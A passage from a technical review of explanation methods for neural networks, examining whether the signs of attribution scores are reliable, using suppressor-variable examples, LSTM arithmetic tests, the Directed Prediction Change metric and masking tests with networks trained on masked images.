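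| Signal | Noise | a | b | Output a − b | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

The output is correct in every row, but the score of b depends only on the noise. In each class, it is −2 in one case and +2 in the other. Noise can also reverse the sign of the informative channel's score, as in the second row, where a gets −1 although the signal is +1.

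Every sign in the table correctly describes the model. Raising b by 1 while holding a fixed would lower the output by 1. But when the noise rises by 1, both channels rise together and the output stays the same. The negative weight therefore predicts the effect of artificially changing one recording, but not the effect of a change in the heartbeat.

A suppressor can also have a positive weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel a positive weight twice as large as the first channel's. The correlation between prediction and class is 0.92 with both channels, 0.83 with the first alone and 0.04 with the second alone. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional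 Connectome* gives a simpler case. If one brain connection measures a behaviour minus noise and another measures only that noise, the best model adds them, giving each a weight of +1.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general formula for two features with normally distributed noise, where only a carries information about the class. If the noise has standard deviations sₐ and s_b and correlation c, the weights of the best classifier satisfy:

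w_b = −c · (sₐ/s_b) · wₐ

The suppressor's weight therefore has the opposite sign to the noise correlation when wₐ is positive. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, b's weight is about −1.01 times a's for a correlation of 0.8 and about +1.01 times a's for a correlation of −0.8. Feature b is equally uninformative in both cases.

Wilming and colleagues then worked out the scores that many explanation methods give for this classifier. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and ordinary Shapley values all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. Deletion tests do not catch the problem, because removing b makes the model's predictions worse. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats such scores as false positives.

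Whether these scores are false depends on what they are supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues adopt a tentative definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the class. By that standard, any score for b is an error. But b does carry information once a is known. If a = 1, b = 2 means the signal is −1 and b = 0 means it is +1, so for a given a, a higher b is evidence against the positive class. An engineer needs b's score to know what would happen if sensor b failed, but a surgeon looking for the brain region that produces the signal should ignore it. Haufe and colleagues warn that relying on classifier weights could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

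### Converting weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues convert the weights of a linear model into what they call activation patterns, which describe how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each channel. For a model with one output, a channel's entry in the pattern is proportional to its covariance with that output. In the table above, the products of a and the output are 3, −1, −1 and 3, which average 1. The products for b are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which average 0. The pattern's entry is therefore positive for a and zero for b.

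Several other methods that Wilming and colleagues examined also gave the suppressor exactly zero. One of them measures how much the average output varies between inputs with different values of a feature. At b = 2 the outputs in the table are +1 and −1, which average 0, and the same is true at b = −2. These methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data as well as the model. But Shapley values that fill in absent features according to their correlations with the known ones also use the data, and they still gave b a non-zero score, because b adds information when a is already known.

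An activation pattern describes a whole dataset, so it can't show what drove one prediction. Its sign may also be unreliable. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the conversion but keeps only absolute values, on the grounds that the signs can depend on how the classes are labelled, on correlations between brain sources, and on regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small). Stating which class counts as positive would resolve the ambiguity from labelling, but not the other two problems.

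### Networks that add and subtract

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tested signs against a known answer by training small LSTMs to do arithmetic. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. Each sequence contained two numbers to combine, at random positions, among other numbers the network had to ignore. Fifty networks learned to add the two numbers, which could be positive or negative. Another 50 learned to subtract the second from the first, with all numbers between 0.5 and 1. The networks trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the researchers tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The mean squared error was below 0.0001.

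If a network computes 0.9 − 0.6, the scores should be +0.9 and −0.6. Across many sequences, the first number's score should then correlate with the number at +1, and the second number's score at −1. For addition, both correlations should be +1.

Four methods passed the addition test: gradient times input, occlusion, one version of LRP, and contextual decomposition, which splits the network's memory into a part due to the chosen number and a part due to everything else. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that on subtraction, only gradient times input and the same version of LRP gave correlations near +1 and −1, while the other methods failed completely.

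Occlusion probably failed because masking one number produces a sequence unlike any in training. An adding network can return the number that remains, but a subtracting network must give it a sign that depends on whether it came first or second, and with one number missing it may get the sign wrong. Suppose the network computes 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, but masking the 0.9 makes it treat the 0.6 as the first number and return +0.6 instead of −0.6. The occlusion score of the first number is then 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, although its true contribution is +0.9. The score would correctly describe how masking changes the network's output but have the wrong sign for the subtraction.

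LRP's results depended on how it handled gates, the units in an LSTM that multiply a signal to control how much of it gets through. The successful version passes all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Three versions that share the relevance between the two failed even on addition. LRP and gradient times input are equivalent in ReLU networks, but that equivalence does not cover LSTMs, so each method's success here is separate evidence.

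As in the Sensitivity-n experiment, high correlations do not guarantee correct signs. If the answer is p − q, scores of p − 1.5 for p and 1.5 − q for q would have perfect correlations and the right sum, but both signs would be wrong when p and q are between 0.5 and 1. Gradient times input is very unlikely to give the wrong signs here, because a smooth network that subtracts so accurately must have slopes close to +1 and −1.

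A correct attribution sign matches the sign of the slope in the subtraction task, where all the numbers are positive, but not for the negative numbers in the addition task.

### Directed Prediction Change

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Directed Prediction Change* that deletion tests are unfair to methods that describe slopes, because the tests reward a quick fall in the output. Suppose a feature has a positive slope and a value below the average. Replacing that value with the average raises the feature and therefore the output. The slope correctly predicted this rise, but the test penalizes the method for it.

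Their metric, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), takes the direction of the replacement into account. At each step it uses the product:

sign(score) × sign(change in the feature) × change in the output

In this form, if the score is read as a slope, the product is positive when the output moves in the direction the score predicts. The researchers removed features once from most to least important and once from least to most, and used the weighted area between the two resulting curves as the overall result.

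They compared DPC with the usual test on credit records with 20 features and on photographs of skin lesions. They used a linear model and a deep network for each dataset and evaluated 4,744 combinations of explanation method and settings in total. Under the usual test, the plain gradient did little better than random scores even on the linear models, where it gives the slope exactly. Under DPC, it was clearly the best method on those models. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT's rules, did worse under DPC than under the usual test, and often did worse than random scores on the linear credit model.

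On a linear model, each method gives correct signs for what it measures. The gradient measures the slope and DeepSHAP measures a comparison with the reference, so each does badly on the test designed for the other. Integrated Gradients showed a similar pattern on the deep networks. Its last step multiplies the average slope by the input's difference from the reference. Leaving out that step worsened its results on the usual test and improved them on DPC, though the improvement was smaller for the photographs.

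DPC has a weakness as a test of local slopes because it replaces a feature with its average instead of changing it slightly. In the one-feature case that opens this section, the slope at x = 1 is −1. Replacing x with 0 lowers both the feature and the output, so the product for the slope is (−1) × (−1) × (−0.6) = −0.6. DPC would lower the gradient's score for a correct sign and raise Integrated Gradients' score for a sign that gives the wrong local direction. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller changes in future work.

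Images cause another difficulty because each step replaces many pixels, and DPC sums their scores and sums their changes before taking the signs. Suppose two pixels have slopes of +3 and −2, and the replacement raises them by 1 and 4. The output changes by 3 − 8 = −5, exactly as the slopes predict. But the summed score is +1 and the summed change is +5. Since both are positive, DPC counts the slopes as wrong unless the output rises.

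Iselborn and colleagues also compared DPC with Infidelity, an older metric that adds small random noise to the input and measures the gap between the predicted and actual changes in the output. For all methods except LIME, the rank correlations between the two metrics ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across the four models. Lower is better for Infidelity and higher is better for DPC, so these negative correlations indicate moderate agreement. But among the LIME settings for the deep credit network, the correlation was +0.70, so settings that scored better on one metric tended to score worse on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to the Infidelity values, which were almost identical across those settings. DPC was also eight to ten times faster to compute.

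### A network with hand-set weights

In a trained network, it is hard to know which pixels raise the output for a class and which lower it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by setting the weights by hand. Its network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. It counts the pixels of each of several chosen colours and uses the count as that colour's logit. The output to be explained is a probability, so for the class "red", every red pixel raises the output and every pixel of another chosen colour lowers it. Pixels of the background colour have no effect.

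These signs are relative to the background. The slope question has no useful answer here, because the network recognises a colour with functions that peak at exactly the right red, green and blue values and drop to zero one unit to either side. Making a counted pixel slightly redder or slightly less red would lower the count.

Zhang and colleagues used an F₁ score to measure how well the attribution scores matched the truth. F₁ combines precision (the share of the total attribution score that falls on the right pixels) with recall (how much of the right pixels the attribution scores cover), and they required at least 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored the signs. It failed for both signs when they compared positive scores with the pixels that count for the class, and negative scores with those that count against it. Random signs would give an F₁ of 0.5 if all the attribution scores were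 the same size and fell on the right pixels, and the two kinds of pixel were equally common. The signs therefore seem to have carried little information, although small scores can also reduce recall.

In the hand-set network, DeepSHAP gave a mixture of positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. This is an error, because all pixels of one colour have the same effect by design. DeepSHAP also mixed signs on a photograph classified by VGG16, but there the mixture could in principle reflect real differences between the pixels. The error in the hand-set network supports reading only the size of DeepSHAP's scores, but it does not show that other methods make the same mistake.

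The researchers also used the network to check tests that mask or insert pixels. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another whose output changes unpredictably in response to them, as a trained network's might when an image is masked. They ranked attribution methods by how well each found the pixels that count for the class, and compared this ranking with those from three common tests. The table gives the rank correlations.

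| Effect of unfamiliar colours on the network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate when unfamiliar colours affected the output, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the true one.

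## Training a network on masked images to test the signs

In the hand-set network, the researchers could choose how strongly unfamiliar colours disturbed the output. Nobody can do this with a trained network, and a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything in its training data. Brocki and Chung therefore added masked images to the training data. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had done better on a masking test without their signs in ordinary networks, but they did much better with their signs after the new training.

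### The masking test

In a masking test, researchers rank an input's features by attribution score, replace them with a fill value a few at a time, usually starting with the highest score, and record the output after each step. For images, this is often called pixel-flipping. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives the standard measure, the area under the resulting curve, where smaller is better.

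Signed scores allow a second test, which masks the pixels with the most negative scores first. For example, a linear model of four pixels with scores of +4, +2, −1 and −3, measured from zero, has an output of 2. Replacing the pixels with zeros in highest-first order, from the most positive score down, takes the output from 2 to −2, −4, −3 and 0. In lowest-first order, from the most negative score up, the output goes from 2 to 5, 6, 4 and 0. It rises while the masked pixels have negative scores, then falls.

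*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) reports a test that masked pixels from highest score to lowest, from lowest to highest, and in random order. The researchers expected the output to fall fastest with highest-first masking, which it did on average, and slowest with lowest-first masking. But a slow fall would be expected if the lowest-scoring pixels did not matter. If they are counter-evidence, masking them should raise the output, as Ancona and colleagues saw with their handwritten zero.

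Researchers still use both orders. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) masks patches of photographs in steps of five percentiles and measures the change in the network's confidence.

### How masking artifacts hide a correct sign

A masking artifact is a change in the output caused by the masked image looking strange to the network, rather than by the loss of information. Suppose a pixel is correctly scored at −0.02, so removing its information raises the logit by 0.02. If the grey dot left in its place lowers the logit by 0.05, the logit falls by 0.03 overall. Masking a thousand such pixels lowers the logit by 30 when it should have risen by 20. Someone who looked only at the curve would conclude that all thousand signs were wrong.

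Artifacts can also make a method look better than it is. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP on two photograph classifiers, filling the removed pixels by inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours into the gap. At first, the class score fell by far the fastest with Integrated Gradients. For one photograph of a dog, replacing a tenth of the pixels removed most of the score, yet the picture looked almost intact. Replacing the pixels selected by Integrated Gradients apparently confused the network much as an adversarial example does (an image altered imperceptibly to cause a mistake). Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

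In an earlier paper, Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to estimate how large the artifacts are. They measured the loss of accuracy as the area above each curve, F for highest-first masking and U for lowest-first masking, and treated each area as the sum of an information part and an artifact part. Only the totals can be measured. To separate the parts, they also masked every image with masks made for other images, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. Such masks know nothing about the image, so the information lost should be about the same in both orders, and any difference between the two areas, Fˢ − Uˢ, should come from artifacts. This gives an upper limit:

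artifact part of F ≤ U + (Fˢ − Uˢ)

If F is 12, U is 3, Fˢ is 8 and Uˢ is 7, then artifacts account for at most 4, and the loss of information accounts for between 8 and 12. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the limits were tight enough to rank four attribution methods. SmoothGrad came first when a fifth of the pixels were masked, and all four methods beat a random ranking.

The limit assumes that removing information never improves accuracy, and this assumption matters for signs. Suppose that masking the lowest-scored pixels first removes counter-evidence, which raises accuracy by 2, and causes artifacts, which lower it by 5. Then U is 3, which is smaller than the artifact effect it is supposed to limit. Brocki and Chung reduced this risk by taking U from SquareGrad, which gives its lowest scores to pixels with almost no gradient in either direction.

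They filled the masked pixels from a blurred copy of the image. No fill value is ideal, since a stronger blur removes more of the image but also looks less natural. They chose a radius of 14 pixels because they required accuracy to drop to zero when the whole image was blurred.

### Masking digits by the gradient of the loss

An ordinary network can show the expected rise if the images are simple enough. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, presented at a 2021 workshop, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They put the pixels with the most negative gradients first, because a negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would help the correct class.

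They replaced masked pixels with the dataset's average value. The table gives the accuracy of their ten-digit MNIST network, in per cent. Without masking, it was 99.0 per cent.

| Pixels masked | Random order | Signed, bottom first | Signed, top first | Absolute value, smallest first | Absolute value, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4 | 99.6 | 58.5 | 99.0 | 69.3 |
| 50% | 73.0 | 97.8 | 41.6 | 97.9 | 25.2 |
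| 90% | 20.5 | 89.2 | 22.4 | 77.2 | 14.0 |

Masking the pixels in the bottom tenth of the signed ranking raised accuracy above that for complete images. Masking the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients left accuracy unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues also saw improvements in a network that detects singing in audio recordings, and concluded that the sign matters for the ranking as well as indicating a direction.

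The accuracies need some caution, because the loss gradient is computed from the correct answer and a mask based on it can reveal that answer. A network that distinguished only 0 from 1 reached 99.5 per cent accuracy with 782 of the 784 pixels masked, leaving the two that most favoured the correct label. Those two pixels were at the centre for a 1 and off-centre for a 0. The researchers had used the label to choose them, so their position could reveal it. It is very unlikely that the network needed only those two pixels to read the original digit.

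Accuracy depended heavily on the fill value. It was 78.7 per cent instead of 99.5 when the input's minimum replaced the 782 pixels. When the maximum replaced masked pixels, the pattern reversed: masking the bottom of the ranking hurt and masking the top helped. Subramanian and colleagues think the result depends mainly on whether the digit's edges survive.

The slope explains the reversal more simply. Brightening a pixel at the bottom of the ranking increases the loss and darkening it reduces the loss, so a dark fill value should improve accuracy and a white one should lower it. Llorente and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they switched from black to white. The improvement in accuracy thus supports reading the signs as slopes, but supports reading them as evidence only for the dark fill values.

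### How the ranking of methods depends on the fill value

If the effect of masking depends on the fill value, the choice of the best attribution method may too. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. It ran the deletion test, which is highest-first masking, with 11 fill values, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill value. It was just as unstable for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Someone could therefore improve a particular method's ranking by choosing a suitable fill value.

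A linear model shows why. If feature i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, replacing the value with a fill value r changes the output by:

wᵢ · (r − xᵢ)

With r = 0, masking a feature changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input and the methods that match it in a linear model rank the features perfectly. For any other r, the perfect ranking comes from contributions measured from r, which are wᵢ(xᵢ − r). Picard and colleagues prove the result for zero and also consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature. The output then changes by wᵢ times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, and they conclude that the plain gradient is the best method.

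That conclusion has the sign backwards. The noise averages +0.5, so it raises the output by 1 for a weight of +2 and lowers it by 1.5 for a weight of −3. The fastest way to lower the output is to start with the most negative weight, but the proof puts the most positive weight first. The plain gradient does give the right order here if its values are ranked from most negative to most positive.

The insertion test, which starts from a fully masked image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, gave more stable rankings. Picard and colleagues are not reassured, because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. A method can score well just by quickly making the image resemble the training data again. In the deletion test, most of the score came from images still close to the training data.

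They also found a trade-off among the 11 fill values, since those that removed the most information produced the strangest images. With most of the fills, the network still predicted a class with high confidence when the fill covered the entire image, so the fill was not a neutral input. To fix this, they compute a separate fill image for each network that brings the activations just before the last layer close to zero.

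In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested several attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. Their results show that a poor fill value can make the comparison much less clear. In transformers, researchers can also remove a patch without a fill value by stopping the network from attending to it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

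| Order of masking | Black fill | White fill | No attention to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, which was far darker than any pixel in the test scans, random masking did about as much damage as masking the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest. When the network ignored the masked patches instead, random masking did much less damage, and clearly less than masking the patches that either method ranked highest. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to artifacts. Their network was right on only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans, so the exact numbers may not carry over to more accurate networks.

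### Feature perturbation augmentation

Most work on signs has used convolutional networks, which have no simple equivalent to removing a patch from a transformer's attention. The alternative is to train these networks on masked images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of masking and the network was trained on inputs masked in the same way.

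Brocki and Chung call their version feature perturbation augmentation. It works as follows:

1. Select each training batch for masking with probability p.
2. For a selected batch, draw a masking rate p₁ at random between 0 and a maximum.
3. Go through the pixels of every image in the batch and set each one to zero with probability p₁.
4. With a small probability p₂, also place a square of zeros at a pixel, with a random side length between 1 and s pixels.

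The masked training images therefore include both scattered dots and small blocks, with light and heavy masking, while the other batches contain complete images. The training does not use attribution scores, and the same trained network is used to test every method, whereas the ROAR test retrains the network separately for each one.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Food101 and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of batches masked, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
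| Maximum rate for single pixels | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a square, p₂ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Largest side of a square, s | 3 | 10 |

Brocki and Chung chose p and the maximum rate after a limited search on CIFAR-10 and Food101, a set of food photographs. They reused the Food101 settings for ImageNet because a search there would have taken too much computation. They describe the scheme as a heuristic that worked and say that many alternatives are possible.

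The description is unclear about where squares can start. In the text, they start only at pixels that step 3 has already selected, while in the printed algorithm they can start anywhere. With the ImageNet settings, a masked image would lose on average roughly 20 per cent of its pixels under the first version and 42 per cent under the second. At the maximum rate, it would lose about 38 and 52 per cent, respectively. In either case, the network is trained on few images that are almost entirely masked, so the later part of a masking curve is less trustworthy than the beginning.

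### Signed and unsigned scores on three datasets

Brocki and Chung trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on each of the two larger datasets, with and without the masked images. They computed scores with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and SquareGrad. For unsigned scores, they summed the absolute values across the three colour channels. For signed scores, they multiplied the plain gradient or SmoothGrad by the input and summed the channels, keeping their signs. Integrated Gradients already includes such a multiplication, and SquareGrad has no signed version.

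They then masked pixels with zeros in both orders and tracked the logit, divided by its value for the complete image. They averaged the curves over all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and over 5,000 random test images from each of the other datasets. They measured quality by the area between the lowest-first and highest-first curves. A large area means the method separates the pixels that support the class from those that do not.

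In the four-pixel model, the signed order gives gaps between the two curves of 7, 10 and 7 after the first three steps, a total of 24. Ranking the same pixels by size, ignoring sign, gives the order +4, −3, +2, −1. Masking from the largest down changes the output from 2 to −2, 1, −1 and then 0, and masking from the smallest up changes it to 3, 1, 4 and then 0. These gaps total only 10, because large positive and large negative pixels are masked together and their effects partly cancel.

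A signed method can beat its unsigned version on this measure only if its signs carry information about the effect of masking. If the scores had the right sizes but random signs, the two orders would mask similar mixtures of pixels and the expected area would be zero. Reversing all the signs would change the area in the example to −24.

The table gives the results. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are at most 1.0 in either direction.

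| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Integrated Gradients, signed | Integrated Gradients, unsigned | Gradient times input, signed | Plain gradient, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | Ordinary | 83.5% | 11.6 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| Food101 | Masked | 81.5% | 67.7 | 29.4 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.2% | 15.9 | 29.2 | 6.2 | 14.6 |
| ImageNet | Masked | 74.7% | 61.8 | 29.2 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
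| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.0% | 14.0 | 21.9 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Masked | 92.7% | 59.6 | 34.9 | 47.0 | 16.9 |

Discarding the sign improved Integrated Gradients on all three datasets in the ordinary networks, but keeping it roughly doubled the area in the networks with masked training. Masked training improved the signed scores by a factor of four to eight. It improved the unsigned scores of Integrated Gradients by 30 per cent on Food101, by 59 per cent on CIFAR-10 and not at all on ImageNet. Masked training reduced accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on Food101, 1.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

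SmoothGrad followed the same pattern but started higher. On Food101, training on masked images raised the area for its signed version from 30.3 to 69.4 and for its unsigned version from 22.2 to 28.9. On CIFAR-10, the signed version reached 80.5, the largest area for that dataset. SquareGrad was the best unsigned method throughout, but its area on Food101 hardly changed, from 31.2 to 31.3. An analyst who tested only ordinary networks on Food101 or ImageNet would have picked SquareGrad and concluded that signs were not worth keeping.

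A fixed drop in output for each masked pixel cannot explain these results. If masking each pixel in the four-pixel model lowered the output by an extra 2, both curves would drop by the same amount at every step, and the area between them would still be 24. The artifacts must therefore affect the two masking orders differently, or stop the network from responding normally to the remaining pixels.

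The sizes of the scores may explain part of the difference. Both signed orders start with scores of large magnitude, so both disturb the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, and both curves may collapse early. An unsigned ranking puts those pixels at one end only. In an ordinary network, much of its area may come from predicting where a grey dot does the most harm. The training may also have changed how the network uses individual pixels, in which case cleaner measurement would not explain all of the improvement.

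### The early rise in the logit

After masked training, the logit for the signed scores rose before it fell in lowest-first order on all three datasets. In the ordinary networks, it fell quickly from the start, as it would if an artifact lowered it by 0.05 and outweighed a gain of 0.02. The highest-first curves also fell more slowly after masked training, which is consistent with smaller artifacts.

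Two comparisons make the rise more convincing. Masking pixels in random order did not produce it, so the training had not simply taught the network to give a higher logit to any masked image. Masking them in order of unsigned scores, lowest first, did not produce it either. That order begins with pixels whose scores are near zero.

In a third comparison, Brocki and Chung trained networks with random erasing, an existing technique that covers one random rectangle of an image. The accuracy of these networks was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary networks', but their logits still fell at once under lowest-first masking, as the ordinary networks' did. Training with one missing rectangle evidently did not prepare them for thousands of scattered dots, so the training masks have to resemble the test masks.

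The curves alone depend only on the order of the scores, so, like the correlations in the Sensitivity-n experiment, they cannot show where zero should be. Brocki and Chung therefore plotted the pixels' scores below the logit curve, in the order of masking. The logit rose while the pixels being masked had negative scores, which is evidence that the order is right and that zero is in about the right place.

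The curve need not peak exactly where the scores reach zero. If masking itself still lowers the logit by 0.01 per pixel after the training, masking a pixel with a score of −0.02 raises the logit by a net 0.01, but masking one with a score of −0.005 lowers it by a net 0.005. The curve would then peak before the scores reach zero. The plots also average over thousands of images, whose individual curves may peak at different points.

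### Alternating signs in one photograph

Brocki and Chung looked more closely at one randomly chosen Food101 photograph, which the network correctly classified as beef tartare. The Integrated Gradients scores were concentrated on the dish, where their signs alternated over short distances. The strongest positive and strongest negative scores each covered about 2 per cent of the image, mostly on the food. The logit's early rise in lowest-first order coincided with masking pixels with large negative scores, and its early fall in highest-first order coincided with masking pixels with large positive scores.

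Masking the negative pixels on the dish raised the logit. If the signs were noise, masking those pixels would have removed random bits of the beef, and the logit should have fallen. Brocki and Chung conclude that the alternating signs "may not be a bug but a feature". In their view, the network focuses on the same object as a person would, but may find evidence and counter-evidence within it that alternate from pixel to pixel. They warn against adjusting explanations to match what people expect to see.

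This challenges the argument that signs should be discarded because they alternate, but it does not contradict the finding that max-pooling and strided convolutions create alternating patterns. The alternation could be a real effect of the pixels on the network and still depend more on the network's layout than on beef.

In the abstract of an early version of the paper, Brocki and Chung also claimed that the sign of a score may be more meaningful than researchers had assumed. In the abstracts for a 2023 workshop and the published paper, they claimed only that the training makes networks more robust to masking and the evaluation more trustworthy. They did not withdraw the idea about signs, since the published paper still contains the beef tartare example and the conclusion about alternating signs. But the claim about robustness and evaluation is better supported, because the curves cover thousands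 of images, while they studied alternation closely in only one.

### Groups of pixels, one fill value and random masks

A masking curve shows the joint effect of all the pixels masked so far, so it can rise even when many of the signs are wrong. Suppose 100 pixels each have a score of −0.02. The sign is right for 70 of them, and masking any of these raises the logit by 0.02, but masking any of the other 30 lowers it by 0.02. Masking all 100 then raises the logit by 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. If all the signs were right, the logit would rise by 2, but this shortfall is hard to notice in a normalised average curve.

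Interactions between features are another difficulty. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises pixel-flipping for assuming that features act separately. When the thousandth pixel is masked, 999 others are already gone, so its effect may differ from its effect in the complete image. To test whether the alternation of signs matters, one could mask the immediate neighbours of the negative pixels instead. If the logit rose just as much, the exact position of the minus signs would not matter.

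All the experiments filled masked pixels with zero. Because the images were rescaled before training, zero meant mid-grey or the average colour. Gradient times input also measures contributions relative to zero, so its scores and the test use the same baseline. For Integrated Gradients, Brocki and Chung describe the baseline as black. If it was, the scores and the test used different baselines. For example, the dark grey beetle pixel had a score of −0.6 relative to black, which suggests that removing it would raise the output. But changing its brightness from 0.3 to mid-grey, at 0.5, lowers the output by 0.4.

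The area between the curves also depends on the fill value. Picard and colleagues tested the same kind of measure with ten fill values and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the fill value. Their networks were not trained on masked images, so such training might make the rankings more stable. Brocki and Chung suggest that other fills, such as blur or random values, should work if the training images contain them too.

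Tracking the logit is also a limitation, because masking the negative pixels can raise the logit for "beef tartare" without making that label more probable relative to other dishes.

Finally, the networks were trained on random masks, but Brocki and Chung chose the test masks from the network's own gradients, so the remaining pixels may form a pattern that happens to raise the logit, as in an adversarial example. Random masks almost never contain such patterns, so neither the training nor the random-order comparison accounts for them. If such a pattern raised the logit, the negative signs would still be correct about the effect of setting the masked pixels to zero, but those pixels might not have been counter-evidence in the original image. Masks made for other images, which Brocki and Chung had used in their earlier paper, would help to distinguish counter-evidence from this effect, because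 they have the typical structure of a gradient-based mask without being fitted to the image being tested. The code and trained weights are available in the repository *Feature Perturbation Augmentation*, so other researchers could run this comparison without retraining the networks.

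## Single-patch and masked-word tests of the sign

A masking curve combines the effects of many pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) 
instead deletes one patch at a time. To limit masking artifacts, it first fine-tunes the network on images with one patch missing, as in the test.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

The test divides each image into 16 patches. It replaces patch m with zeros and records the drop dₘ in the logit of the target class. It also adds up the pixel scores inside the patch to get aₘ. The in-domain single-deletion score is the average, over N test images, of the rank correlation r between the two lists:

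(1/N) Σ r[(a₁, …, a₁₆), (d₁, …, d₁₆)]

A result of 1 would be perfect.

For fine-tuning, Hesse and colleagues blanked one random patch in half of the training images and left the other half complete. The test compares the complete image with each of its 16 damaged versions, so complete and damaged images have equal weight there too. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, so these masks, unlike masks based on the loss gradient, can't reveal the class.

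The fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on complete ImageNet photographs from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. When the researchers deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage, accuracy was 41.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 54.0 per cent after. By several measures, the network otherwise stayed similar to the original.

They also repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random noise and with a blurred image as the fill. The resulting rankings of the attribution methods correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for zeros. Picard and colleagues had found that rankings changed considerably with the fill value, but their networks had no such fine-tuning and their tests deleted much more of each image. Either difference could explain why the rankings were stable here.

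### Signed and absolute scores for single patches

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods, counting variants. The table gives results for five methods on a ResNet-50, with signs kept and with absolute values. The last two columns come from the same test without the fine-tuning.

| Method | Fine-tuned, signed | Fine-tuned, absolute | Ordinary, signed | Ordinary, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
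| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference | 0.255 | 0.125 | 0.261 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.111 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.146 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.164 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.065 | −0.006 | 0.155 |

In the fine-tuned network, taking absolute values of the attribution scores roughly halved the results of the two best methods in the table, although earlier studies had found that absolute values did better. Absolute values improved the other three methods, so the sign seems to help only when a method is good at getting it right.

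Comparing signed sums with absolute sums tests whether the signs cancel correctly within a patch. Suppose the pixels of one patch have scores of +5 and −4, and those of another have +2 and +1. The signed sums are 1 and 3, so the second patch should matter more, but the absolute sums are 9 and 3, so the first should. Signed sums can correlate better with the effect of deleting a patch only if the minus signs carry accurate information about that effect. As in the Sensitivity-n experiment, however, the correlation can't show whether the scores have the right zero point.

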